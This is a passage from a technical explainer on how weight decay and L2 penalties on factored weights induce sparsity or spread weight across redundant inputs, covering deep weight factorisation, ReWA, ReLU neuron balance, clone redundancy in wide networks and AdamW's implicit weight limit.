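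### Three factors or more

The same argument works for any number of factors, κ. If w = u₁u₂…u_κ, the average of the squared factors is at least as large as their geometric mean:

(u₁² + … + u_κ²)/κ ≥ (u₁² · … · u_κ²)^(1/κ) = |w|^(2/κ).

The two sides are equal when all the factors have the same size, |w|^(1/κ). An L2 penalty of (λ/2)(u₁² + … + u_κ²) therefore amounts to (κλ/2)|w|^(2/κ) on the effective weight. Putting p = 2/κ into the formula for how splitting changes the penalty gives k^(1−2/κ) for k copies.

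The table shows the smallest sum of squared factors that gives two identical inputs a total weight of 1.

| Factors (κ) | Exponent (2/κ) | All on one copy | Half on each copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3 | 3.78 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 5.66 | 1.41 |

With three factors, a single weight of 1 is the product of three factors of 1, whose squares add up to 3. If two copies each have a weight of 0.5, each of the six factors is the cube root of 0.5, or 0.794, and their squares add up to 3.78. The penalty for the even split is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as large. An ordinary L2 penalty thus spreads weight across identical inputs when κ = 1, does not depend on the split when κ = 2, and selects one copy when κ is 3 or more.

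### From the lasso to neural networks

The two-factor result dates from 1998, when Grandvalet proved that, for linear models, an L1 penalty is equivalent to a form of squared penalty. Grandvalet and Canu (1998), in *Outcomes of the Equivalence of Adaptive Ridge with Least Absolute Shrinkage*, used this equivalence to compute the lasso. Their adaptive ridge adjusts the squared penalty on each weight separately and gives the same estimate as the lasso.

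Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, gave the version with explicit factors and extended it to exponents below 1. Hoff's proof also shows the connection with ridge regression. Replacing u with w/v turns u² + v² into w²/v² + v². For a fixed v, the first term is a ridge penalty on w with strength 1/v². The sum is smallest when v² = |w|, where it equals 2|w|.

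Hoff's algorithm solves the lasso using only ridge regression. It alternates between solving for u with v fixed and solving for v with u fixed. On 100 simulated datasets with 150 observations and 100 inputs, its final objective matched that of standard coordinate descent to within 0.001%. Hoff's algorithm took a median of 16 rounds and coordinate descent took 29, although the amount of computation per round differs between the two methods.

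The products in this algorithm approach zero without reaching it. Rounding small products down to zero is risky, because a factor of zero makes its partner zero in the next round, and both then stay at zero. Hoff addressed this by alternating the algorithm with steps of coordinate descent, which can bring an input back into the model.

In *Smoothing the Edges*, Kolb, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that the equivalence holds for any loss, including that of a neural network. Every local minimum of the factored problem corresponds to a local minimum of the problem with the penalty on w, and vice versa. The proof also covers factors that several weights share. In that case, the penalty selects between groups of weights and spreads weight within each group, much as weight decay does with the neurons of a ReLU network.

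One of the many constructions listed in *Smoothing the Edges* produces sparsity without extra parameters. It trains a single number v for each weight and sets w = v|v|. Since v² = |w|, an L2 penalty on v is an L1 penalty on w. The sparsity depends on how quickly w changes as v moves away from zero.

### Deep weight factorisation

In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole networks by replacing every weight and bias with a product of two, three or four factors. They trained the factors with weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. After training, they multiplied the factors together and set any product smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to zero. They measured sparsity by the compression ratio, the total number of weights divided by the number of nonzero weights, so a ratio of 100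 means 99% of the weights are zero.

The comparison with ordinary L1 training used LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. At 80% test accuracy, the two-factor network reached a compression ratio of about 350. The three-factor network was up to four times sparser than the two-factor one at the same accuracy. SGD with an L1 penalty did much worse, because the penalty's constant slope can push a small weight past zero in one step and back again in the next.

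Kolb and colleagues then deleted the smallest weights from all the networks to check whether L1 training had found a sparse solution that these oscillations hid. At 80% accuracy, the L1 network still needed twice as many weights as the two-factor network and three times as many as the three-factor one.

The L1 and two-factor problems have the same minima, so the twofold gap must come from which minimum SGD approaches and how closely, not from a better penalty. Only the step from two factors to three changes the penalty. The comparison covers just one small network and leaves out an L1 update that stops at zero, like the one Fleuret used.

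The broader tests compared factorisation with pruning, which removes weights before or after training according to some measure of their importance. The table gives the highest compression ratio at which each method stayed within five percentage points of the dense network's accuracy.

| Network and image dataset | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | Best pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | 141 | 506 | 486 | 156 |
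| LeNet-5, Kuzushiji-MNIST | 52 | 75 | 75 | 22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 466 | 573 | 445 | 211 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 484 | 440 | 215 | 46 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 60 | 67 | 13 | 60 |

Three factors did best or tied for best in four of the five cases. Four factors did worse than two on the larger networks, and in a separate test on handwritten digits, using more than four did not help and made training unstable. The penalty selects more strongly as κ grows, but optimisation also becomes harder. Factorisation helps less at moderate sparsity. When 90% of the weights in LeNet-300-100 were zero, deleting the smallest weights after training gave 98.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 97.5% for two factors.

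### Why training may miss the sparse solution

The penalty on the factors equals a penalty of |w|^(2/κ) only when the factors of each weight are equal in size. Training usually starts with unequal factors. For two factors, one step of gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by

(1 − ηλ)² − η²g²,

where η is the step size and g is the slope of the data loss with respect to w. If η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and g is negligible, halving the imbalance takes about 35,000 steps. Larger steps shorten this time, both by strengthening the decay and through the term η²g².

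Kolb and colleagues observed the same connection in larger networks. In most layers, weights began to reach zero almost exactly when the imbalance between their factors disappeared. Sparsity also depended strongly on the learning rate. With four factors and too low a rate, LeNet-300-100 did not become sparse, though it predicted as well as a version with 99.4% of its weights at zero.

The starting values also need care. In a layer with 300 inputs, a common rule is to draw weights with a typical size of 1/√300, or 0.058. If each of three factors has that size, their product is only about 0.0002, and the signal fades as it passes through the layers. Kolb and colleagues made the factors larger so that the products had the usual variance, and they redrew any factor that was too close to zero or too large. Without these corrections, training consistently failed with more than two factors.

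### Zero as a trap

The slope of the data loss with respect to one factor is g times the product of the others. If all the factors are zero, every slope is zero and the weight stays at zero. With two factors, this is usually a problem only at exactly zero. As Hoff points out, (0, 0) can be stationary without being a minimum. If the input is useful enough for the lasso to give it a nonzero weight, small equal factors of the right sign grow exponentially.

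With three factors, the weight on even a useful input can get stuck at zero. When all three factors equal u, the data term increases each one at a rate proportional to u², while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to u. Decay is stronger close to zero, so zero is a local minimum for any positive λ.

For the earlier target y = x, with λ = 0.1, the best three-factor solution has a weight of 0.896 and a total objective of 0.145, compared with 0.5 at a weight of zero. But if the factors start below 0.1 (a weight below 0.001), gradient descent with small steps shrinks them to zero.

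The same mechanism determines how weight is divided between two copies of x. Suppose their weights start at 0.01 and 0.03, and the factors of each weight are equal. With two factors, both weights grow by the same percentage at each step, so they keep their ratio of 1 to 3 and finish at 0.225 and 0.675. With three factors, the larger weight grows by a higher percentage. As the larger weight accounts for more of the target, fitting the target increases the smaller weight by less than decay shrinks it, and the weights finish at 0 and 0.896. Swapping the starting values would reverse the result.

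The selected input need not be the better one. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, where the target is x₁, the lasso has a single solution, which uses only x₁. Three factors with λ = 0.1 add a local minimum at (0, 0.792), which uses only x₂. Training reaches this minimum if the weights start at 0.0005 and 0.03. Its mean squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.011 for the solution that uses x₁.

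Building each weight from three factors leaves fewer connections for someone reading the weights to follow. But a zero is even weaker evidence of whether an input is relevant than it is in a lasso model, because training again from another starting point may keep a different input. Kolb and colleagues measured sparsity and accuracy but did not test whether people found the resulting networks easier to understand.

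### ReWA and the effect of adaptive steps

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, proposed ReWA (reparameterisation, weight decay and adaptive learning rate), a method that aims to make it easier for weights to leave zero. ReWA stores one number y for each weight and sets w = y^κ, which is equivalent to multiplying κ equal factors. κ is odd so that the weight can have either sign.

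The simplest example has the loss (w − 1)² and starts at y = −1, so the weight has to change sign. Gradient descent on the factors multiplies the slope of the loss by y^(κ−1), which is almost zero when y is near zero. With a small learning rate, y never becomes positive. If the update leaves out that multiplier, y converges to 1.

ReWA uses an intermediate multiplier, y^M, with M usually smaller than κ − 1. This change also alters the penalty. Training settles where the pull of decay, λy, cancels y^M times the slope of the loss. At such a point the slope has size λ|y|^(1−M), which equals λ|w|^((1−M)/κ). A penalty with that slope is proportional to

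|w|^(1 + (1−M)/κ).

For κ = 9, the choice of M changes the effect on two identical inputs as follows.

| M | Exponent | Cost of an even split | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10/9 | 0.93 | spreads |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | indifferent |
| 2 | 8/9 | 1.08 | selects weakly |
| 8 (ordinary gradient step) | 2/9 | 1.71 | selects strongly |

The number of factors therefore doesn't determine the penalty's exponent by itself if the optimiser rescales the factors' steps. In their best setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Xu and colleagues used κ = 9 and M = 2. The 2/κ rule would give an exponent of 2/9, but the actual one is 8/9, close to the L1 penalty's exponent of 1. Their theorem is also weaker than the equivalence for ordinary factors, because it shows only that, after enough steps, each weight is either near zero or near a point where the slopes of the loss and the penalty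 cancel.

Xu and colleagues compared ReWA with SGD under an L1 penalty, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ReWA preserved accuracy at higher compression ratios in both cases. They tried five L1 penalty strengths on CIFAR-10 and showed the best, but they give only one for ImageNet. The ImageNet network used κ = 3 and M = 2, which gives an exponent of 2/3. Its step rule also included a small constant that adds a further penalty, mainly on small weights.

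They report that ReWA combined with AdamW, a widely used adaptive optimiser, reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a compression ratio of 10, 91.5% at 82 and 90.3% at 122, but only 82.3% at 158. Deep weight factorisation with three factors stayed within five points of the dense network's accuracy at a ratio of 573 on the same architecture and dataset. The training set-ups differ, and Xu and colleagues did not test the two methods side by side, so it is unclear from these figures which is better, but there is reason to doubt that high sparsity requires the adaptive step.

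As in the LeNet comparison, much of L1's apparent weakness relative to ReWA comes from using SGD to minimise the L1-penalised loss. In a linear problem with 2,000 examples and 10,000 inputs, only one of which was useful, ReWA did about as well as the lasso fitted by coordinate descent. Both found sparser solutions than SGD with an L1 penalty.

The second result is from an experiment that removed parts of ReWA on CIFAR-10. With M = 0 and κ = 9, the network did about as well with weight decay as without it. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence for the adaptive step. A more specific explanation is that, with an exponent of 10/9, the penalty does not tend to set weights to zero.

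### Sparsity from a small start

Factored models can also find sparse solutions without any penalty if their weights start close to zero. With two factors, as in Warmuth and colleagues' networks, the weights of useful inputs grow exponentially while the others barely move.

Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have covariances of 1 and 0.1 with the target in the training sample, and the second covariance is due only to noise. If both weights start at 0.000001, the second weight is only about 0.000005 when the first reaches 0.9. If they start at 0.01, the second has reached 0.018 by then. In both cases the second weight eventually grows to 0.1, fitting the noise, so this approach needs early stopping.

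An L2 penalty on the factors removes that need. With λ = 0.2, for instance, the second input's covariance is too small to offset the penalty, so that input's weight goes to zero however long training lasts.

Xu and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which some weights have no effect on the training loss. Decay removes these weights. Without it, they receive no gradient and stay at their starting values, so a model that starts with large weights cannot become sparse. Xu and colleagues also cite Woodworth and co-authors (2020), who found that factored models lose their tendency towards sparse solutions when they start with large weights. Training without decay then behaves as if it had an L2 penalty on the effective weights.

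Weight decay and small initialisation also have different effects on the weights of identical inputs. The table shows the final weights on two copies of x under gradient descent with small steps, when the factors of each weight start equal.

| Factors (κ) | No decay, from 0.01 and 0.03 | No decay, from 0.001 and 0.003 | λ = 0.1, from 0.01 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 and 0.510 | 0.499 and 0.501 | 0.476 and 0.476 |
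| 2 | 0.250 and 0.750 | 0.250 and 0.750 | 0.225 and 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.068 and 0.932 | 0.015 and 0.985 | 0 and 0.896 |

With three factors and no decay, the larger weight grows faster, and smaller initial values widen the gap between the two weights. The smaller weight never returns to zero, because nothing shrinks it once the two together fit the target. According to Kolb and colleagues, earlier theory shows that under a squared loss, extra factors without decay do not produce the penalties with exponents below 1. The 2/κ rule therefore describes models trained with explicit decay, and a sparse result from small initial values is not evidence that it applies.

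## ReLU networks: selection between neurons, spreading within them

Deep weight factorisation adds factors deliberately, but an ordinary neural network already multiplies trained weights together, because each signal passes through a neuron's incoming weights and then its outgoing weights. In ReLU networks, weight decay therefore acts like an L1 penalty on whole neurons and can reduce some neurons' weights to zero. Within each remaining neuron, it still spreads weight over redundant inputs. In both shallow and deep networks, splitting a neuron's contribution among exact copies doesn't change the penalty.

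### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron has a list of input weights, w, and a list of output weights, v. It computes the weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and adds v·max(0, w·x) to the next layer.

Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's input weights by a positive number scales its signal by the same factor, and dividing its output weights by that factor cancels the change. Suppose a neuron has input weights (3, 4) and a single output weight of 0.2. Dividing the input weights by 5 and multiplying the output weight by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) and 1. The neuron still computes the same function, but the sum of its squared weights falls from 25.04 to 2.

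The norm of a list of weights, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The inequality for two factors applies to norms too:

‖w‖² + ‖v‖² ≥ 2‖w‖·‖v‖,

with equality when the two norms are the same. If a network minimises a loss with weight decay, its input and output norms must therefore match at every ReLU neuron, since otherwise rescaling a neuron would lower the penalty without affecting the loss. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, call this the neural balance theorem. It holds for networks of any depth and for any unit whose output grows in proportion to its input, such as the leaky ReLU, but not for tanh neurons, whose output levels off.

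### The cost of a whole neuron

When a neuron is balanced, its penalty of (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²) equals λ‖w‖·‖v‖. Parhi and Nowak then rescale every neuron so that its input weights have norm 1, which moves its size into the output weights. The total penalty becomes λ times the sum of the norms ‖v‖, which statisticians call the group lasso. It adds up unsquared norms, as the lasso adds up absolute values, so it tends to set whole groups of weights to zero. Here each group is one neuron's output weights. According to Parhi and Nowak, the early version of this result, from 1998, became well known only after it was rediscovered in 2015.

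A single neuron shows how the penalty can switch it off. Let the target be max(0, x), where x is symmetric about zero and has a variance of 1, and let the neuron compute c·max(0, x). The average of max(0, x)² is ½, so training minimises

¼(1 − c)² + λc,

which gives c = 1 − 2λ. With λ = 0.1 the neuron supplies 80% of the target, and with λ at 0.5 or above its best size is exactly zero.

In a larger network, a neuron keeps a nonzero size only if the average product of its signal and the remaining error reaches λ, with its input weights scaled to a norm of 1. Each input in the lasso must meet the same condition. A linear model's inputs are fixed, but training can change the direction of a neuron's input weights until its signal meets the condition.

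### Few neurons, many input weights

Within a neuron, ‖w‖ is still an L2 norm. If a neuron needs a total weight of 1 on two identical inputs, the weights (1, 0) have a norm of 1 and (0.5, 0.5) have a norm of 0.71. The even split has the smallest norm, as in ridge regression. Splitting the weight evenly across k copies reduces the neuron's penalty to 1/√k of its value with all the weight on one copy. In a linear model the ratio is 1/k, because the penalty is the squared norm.

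Suppose a network has ten copies of x as inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, and must compute max(0, x) exactly. The table compares four ways of doing it, with every neuron balanced.

| Arrangement | Nonzero weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, connected to one copy | 2 | 2 |
| Ten neurons, each connected to a different copy | 20 | 2 |
| One neuron, connected to all ten copies | 11 | 0.63 |
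| Ten neurons, each connected to all ten copies | 110 | 0.63 |

Connecting a neuron to all ten copies reduces the penalty by more than two-thirds, while the number of active neurons does not affect it. In the third arrangement, 99 of the 100 neurons are off, and 1,089 of the network's 1,100 weights are zero. The network is very sparse, but the penalty has not selected an input, because the one active neuron has a weight of 0.18 on every copy.

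Switching off neurons therefore doesn't help a network ignore useless inputs. The penalty depends on each neuron's input weights only through their norm, so on a fully connected first layer the penalty is rotation invariant however few neurons remain active. This is consistent with the large weights that Warmuth and colleagues found on noise pixels.

### One neuron for several outputs

The output weights also enter the penalty through an L2 norm, so weight decay spreads a neuron's effect across the outputs it is useful for. Suppose two outputs depend on the same signal. Two separate neurons with input norms of 1 and output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a combined penalty of 2. A single neuron with an input norm of 1 and output weights (1, 1) has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. With ten outputs, the penalty is 10 for separate neurons and about 3.16 for a single shared neuron.

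Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, proved that the two signals don't need to be identical. If two neurons contribute to different outputs and their input weights point in sufficiently similar directions, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the total of loss and penalty. Sharing leaves fewer neurons to examine, but someone tracing how the network recognises one class will keep finding neurons that also contribute to others.

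Shenouda and colleagues tested this on a small problem with 50 examples, two inputs and three outputs, using targets generated by a random network with five neurons. They trained three networks of 150 neurons for two million steps with the Adam optimiser. After training, 5 neurons were active in the network with weight decay, 85 in the one with an L1 penalty and 130 in the one with neither. The five neurons under weight decay contributed to all three outputs.

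The result for weight decay fits the theory, although splitting the five neurons into exact copies would not have increased the penalty, so the low count also depends on how training went. The L1 result is harder to explain. For a balanced neuron, an L1 penalty on both input and output weights equals twice the square root of the product of their L1 norms. Splitting a neuron in two would multiply that penalty by 1.41, so L1 should select between neurons more strongly than weight decay does. Shenouda and colleagues used the largest coefficient that still let each network fit the data, and for L1 this was a thousand times smaller than for weight decay. The 85 active neurons probably reflect the difficulty of training with the L1 penalty, and are not good evidence that L2 is better at removing neurons.

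### Why copies of a neuron cost nothing extra

Any ReLU neuron can be replaced by two copies, each with its input and output weights divided by √2, without changing the function or the L2 penalty. Each copy contributes half of the original output, because its activation and its output weights are both 1/√2 times as large. Each also has half the original sum of squared weights. The same works for m copies with weights divided by √m, and for unequal shares. For example, copies that supply 90% and 10% of the output have the original weights multiplied by √0.9 and √0.1.

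Depth doesn't alter this, because copying a hidden neuron changes only the weights into and out of it. Copying a neuron in the middle of a 50-layer network therefore has the same effect on the penalty as copying one in a network with a single hidden layer. In the 2/κ rule, the number of factors is two wherever the neuron is.

An L2 penalty in a deep network discourages separate parallel paths, but not duplicate neurons that share all their connections. A chain from an input through two neurons to an output, with three weights of 1, has squared weights that add up to 3. If two separate chains each supply half the output, their squared weights add up to at least 3.78, the figure for an even split with three factors. If you instead copy each neuron in the original chain, both copies of the first neuron connect to both copies of the second. The network then has two incoming weights of 0.71, four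 middle weights of 0.5 and two outgoing weights of 0.71, and their squares still add up to 3.

Near-copies have a slightly larger L2 penalty than a single neuron that replaces them. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) shows that you can merge two neurons if they are active on the same training examples and have output weights of the same sign. The merged neuron gives the same outputs on those examples and has a smaller norm than the two combined. For two equally large neurons with one output, whose input weights point 60 degrees apart, merging reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.73. At 10 degrees it reduces the penalty only to 1.99, and at zero degrees it saves nothing. Weight decay therefore favours aligning similar neurons, but doesn't favour merging them once they are aligned.

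In a compression experiment, Shenouda and colleagues found that removing many neurons can change the penalty only slightly. They used VGG-19, an image classifier trained with weight decay to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. Its last hidden layer had 512 neurons, but their signals varied in only about ten independent directions. Their theory implied that 100 neurons or fewer would be enough. They kept the input weights fixed and searched for the output weights that reproduced the layer's output with the smallest group lasso penalty.

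The search left 99 neurons. Test accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90%, and the sum of squared weights in the whole network went from 3,823 to 3,817. Training with weight decay had thus left that layer with five times as many neurons as it needed, at almost no extra penalty. In another classifier, AlexNet, the same method reduced the last hidden layer from 4,096 neurons to 555, but the sum of squares also fell by 16%, so ordinary training had not brought that network close to the minimum of its objective.

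### Clones in wide image classifiers

The most direct evidence that wide networks duplicate their features comes from *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021). Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues kept a random group of neurons from a network's last hidden layer, set the others to zero, and measured the test error without retraining. They drew 500 random groups of each size.

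Doimo and colleagues used a five-layer fully connected network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and two kinds of convolutional network, Wide-ResNet-28 and DenseNet40. The Wide-ResNets classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and the DenseNets classified only CIFAR-10. For each task, they combined the predictions of many wide networks to estimate the lowest error that greater width could achieve. They then looked at how far each random group's error was above that estimate.

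Once a group was large enough, this excess error fell in proportion to width^(−1/2), so four times as many neurons halved it, the same rate at which averages of independent measurements improve. Full networks followed the same law, and a random group of neurons did about as well as a full network with that many neurons in its last hidden layer. Doimo and colleagues call a group large enough to do this a clone. A clone took about 50 of the 512 neurons for the digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

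Two further measurements support this reading. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from one clone, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Clones thus carry the same information plus independent noise. Each clone is a group of neurons, though, so the experiment doesn't show that any single neuron has an exact copy.

Clones appeared only when a network was trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. When Doimo and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the error of random groups no longer followed the width^(−1/2) law, and the reconstruction errors remained correlated. A DenseNet gave the same result. With weight decay, the Wide-ResNet reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and the clones finished forming over the next 20 epochs.

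ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was the exception. Even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, a ResNet50 misclassified about 8% of the training images and showed no sign of clones. Doimo and colleagues attribute the absence of clones to the training error, but their ImageNet networks also used a weight decay coefficient of 0.00004, compared with 0.0005 for CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training error from that of weight decay. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) describes the same work, but it is a thesis written in 2022, not a newer test.

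Clones need weight decay even though splitting a neuron into copies need not change the penalty. One possible explanation is that decay removes the parts of each neuron's signal that don't help to fit the data, leaving a wide layer with many neurons but few distinct features. The surplus neurons can then remain because merging them wouldn't lower the penalty. Doimo and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, and the balance argument may not apply directly to their convolutional networks. These normally include batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's signal to a standard size whatever the size of its input weights.

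### Diffused redundancy

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found redundancy even in networks trained on ImageNet. They took random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer and trained a linear classifier on each subset for a different task. A random 20% of a ResNet50's neurons gave accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of the full layer's. The table shows the share of neurons they could discard at random and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

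| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flower species | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

These results are compatible with the ImageNet exception because the two tests measured different things. Doimo and colleagues kept the original output weights and all 1,000 classes, and looked for a precise law in the last part of the error. Nanda and colleagues fitted new output weights each time and accepted a 10% loss of accuracy. Most of their tasks also had far fewer classes, and a layer that has no redundancy when distinguishing 1,000 classes may have plenty when distinguishing ten.

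The redundancy depended on width. When Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with only eight neurons in the last hidden layer, they needed about 90% of them to come close to the full layer's accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made almost no difference to the redundancy at any strength from 0.1 to 0.8. A penalty on correlations between neurons also made almost no difference. They suggest that this kind of redundancy may be unavoidable in a wide enough layer. They didn't vary weight decay, so their study can't show whether the L2 penalty contributes to it.

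They also found that as they discarded more neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes rather than evenly across all of them. A neuron that hardly affects average accuracy may still matter a good deal for one class, which is a reason for caution about calling it redundant.

### Neurons that line up without merging

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, followed individual neurons while training a network with one input and 200 ReLU neurons on four data points. The target was flat in the middle and rose on either side, a shape that two neurons can produce. The starting weights were large. Without weight decay, a wide network that starts this way can fit the data while its neurons barely change direction.

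With weight decay, training went through three stages:

1. By epoch 447 the network had fitted the data, but its neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions.
2. Until about epoch 16,000, decay shrank the neurons. As they shrank, a larger error remained on the training data, and this error pulled the neurons more strongly towards a few directions.
3. From then until epoch 80,000, the neurons' sizes hardly changed, but two groups of neurons each closed in on a shared direction. The learned function came close to the target, and the error on new data fell long after the network had fitted the training data.

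Xu, Lin and colleagues call this alignment "condensation". Their equations also show why one neuron in a group doesn't displace the others. The difference between a neuron's squared input norm and its squared output weight shrinks as e^(−2λt), so the two are nearly equal late in training. When they are equal, the neuron grows or shrinks at a percentage rate that depends on its direction and the sign of its output weight, but not on its size. Two such neurons with the same direction and sign therefore stay in the same size ratio, as two-factor weights on identical inputs do. Decay does remove neurons that are inactive on every training example, because no gradient from the data opposes it.

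The main theorem assumes that the neurons are exactly balanced and that each one stays active on the same examples. It doesn't guarantee that the shared directions are those of the target, and with other targets the networks ended up with more directions than the target needed. Xu, Lin and colleagues have no theory for transformers, but they also trained a small one on an artificial task, with and without weight decay. Decay aligned the rows of its first-layer query and key matrices and improved accuracy on combinations left out of training.

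Aligned neurons aren't proof that weight decay aligned them. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reports that small starting weights and dropout also produce them. It shows groups of similar neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with much weaker grouping in the first layer, but doesn't isolate the cause.

Aligned neurons are a fairly mild problem for someone trying to understand a ReLU network. If one neuron's input weights are a positive multiple of another's, you can replace the two with a single neuron without changing the function. But looking at one neuron at a time would be misleading, just as it is misleading to look at the weights on identical inputs one at a time.

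### A penalty that does remove copies

Training favours a single neuron over several copies of it only if the penalty raises each neuron's contribution to a power below 1. *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies penalties that raise the product of each neuron's input and output norms to such a power, p. Splitting one neuron into two equal copies multiplies its penalty by 1.23 when p = 0.7 and by 1.52 when p = 0.4. The main theorem states that when p is small enough, the networks that fit the data exactly with the lowest penalty also have the fewest neurons. For a single input and N training examples, they need at most N − 2 neurons. The result covers networks with one output, and whether it extends to several outputs or to deep networks remains open.

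## Adam and AdamW: when weight decay is not an L2 penalty

Weight decay and an L2 penalty have the same effect under plain gradient descent, but developers train most large language models with optimisers that rescale each step, most commonly AdamW, a variant of Adam. Under AdamW, the weights on exact copies of an input still move towards equality, though slowly. For other weights, decay can limit their size instead of steadily pulling them towards zero. Adding an L2 term to the original Adam has a different effect from AdamW's weight decay, and in some image classifiers it switches off whole groups of weights.

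### How Adam rescales each step

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. With a learning rate of η, it changes the weight by

−η · m/√v.

If a weight's gradient stays at 5, m and √v both equal 5, so the weight moves by η. If the gradient stays at 0.005, the weight also moves by η. With steady gradients, Adam resembles sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. When a gradient keeps changing sign, m is smaller than √v and the steps shrink.

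Decay can enter this procedure in two places. The older method adds λw, the slope of the L2 penalty, to the gradient before Adam computes its averages. AdamW computes the averages from the data loss alone and subtracts ηλw from the weight separately. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW and proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces separate decay for an optimiser that rescales different weights by different amounts.

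Suppose two weights are the same size, but one typically has gradients of about 1 and the other of about 0.01. If λ is small, the L2 term inside Adam shrinks the second weight about a hundred times as fast as the first, because Adam divides the term by the typical gradient. AdamW shrinks both at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter also worked out what separate decay would minimise if the typical gradient sizes s₁, s₂, … never changed. It would be the loss plus

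(λ/2)(s₁w₁² + s₂w₂² + …),

an L2 penalty that charges more for weights with large gradients.

In their image classification tests, separate decay reduced Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms. The reason is still unsettled. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that separate decay helps because it makes the weights of different neurons change direction at similar rates, while the L2 term does not.

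### Two copies under AdamW

The weights on two identical inputs have identical gradients, so Adam's averages m and v are also identical for both, and Adam moves both weights by the same amount. As under plain gradient descent, only decay changes the gap between the weights, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. This holds for any batch size, whether or not training converges.

The gap takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to fall to 37% of its starting size. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), λ = 0.1 has become a kind of default for pretraining language models. With that value and a learning rate η of 0.0003, the gap takes about 33,000 steps to fall to 37% and about 150,000 to fall to 1%. Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, so the gap shrinks more slowly. If the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, 22% of the gap remains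 at the end. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) argues for reducing λ in proportion to the learning rate, which would leave 37% of the gap in the same run.

Without decay, the gap between the copies' weights never closes. Adam with an L2 term can equalise the weights in a different way. It can stop only where plain gradient descent with the same penalty could, and the copies have equal weights there.

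AdamW models therefore usually put weight on both copies. Any remaining difference between the two weights comes from their random starting values, because training favours neither copy.

### A limit on the largest weight

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, showed where AdamW can end up. Their theorem applies when:

- the loss has a continuous gradient, and training computes it from the whole dataset at every step;
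- v averages over at least as long a history as m;
- the learning rates never increase, and their sum is infinite;
- the weights converge.

The final weights must then satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for a constrained minimum, for the original loss without a penalty and with every weight at most 1/λ in size. The slope of the loss is zero for any weight inside the limit. A weight at the limit may have a nonzero slope, provided the loss would fall if the weight could grow further. If the loss is convex, the final weights minimise it within the limit.

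Sign descent shows where the limit comes from. Each step changes a weight by −η(sign of the gradient + λw). If the gradient keeps one sign, the weight can rest only where λ|w| = 1. A smaller weight can rest only if the gradient keeps changing sign, so the gradient must be zero at the resting point. With λ = 0.1, for example, a weight of 2 stays put if 60% of the steps go up and 40% go down. Decay therefore affects how often each sign occurs but, unlike an L2 penalty, doesn't move the solution.

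Now suppose the target is 1.5x and the inputs are two copies of x. The table compares the limit with what training reaches.

| λ | Limit, 1/λ | Splits that fit the target within the limit | AdamW's final weights | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
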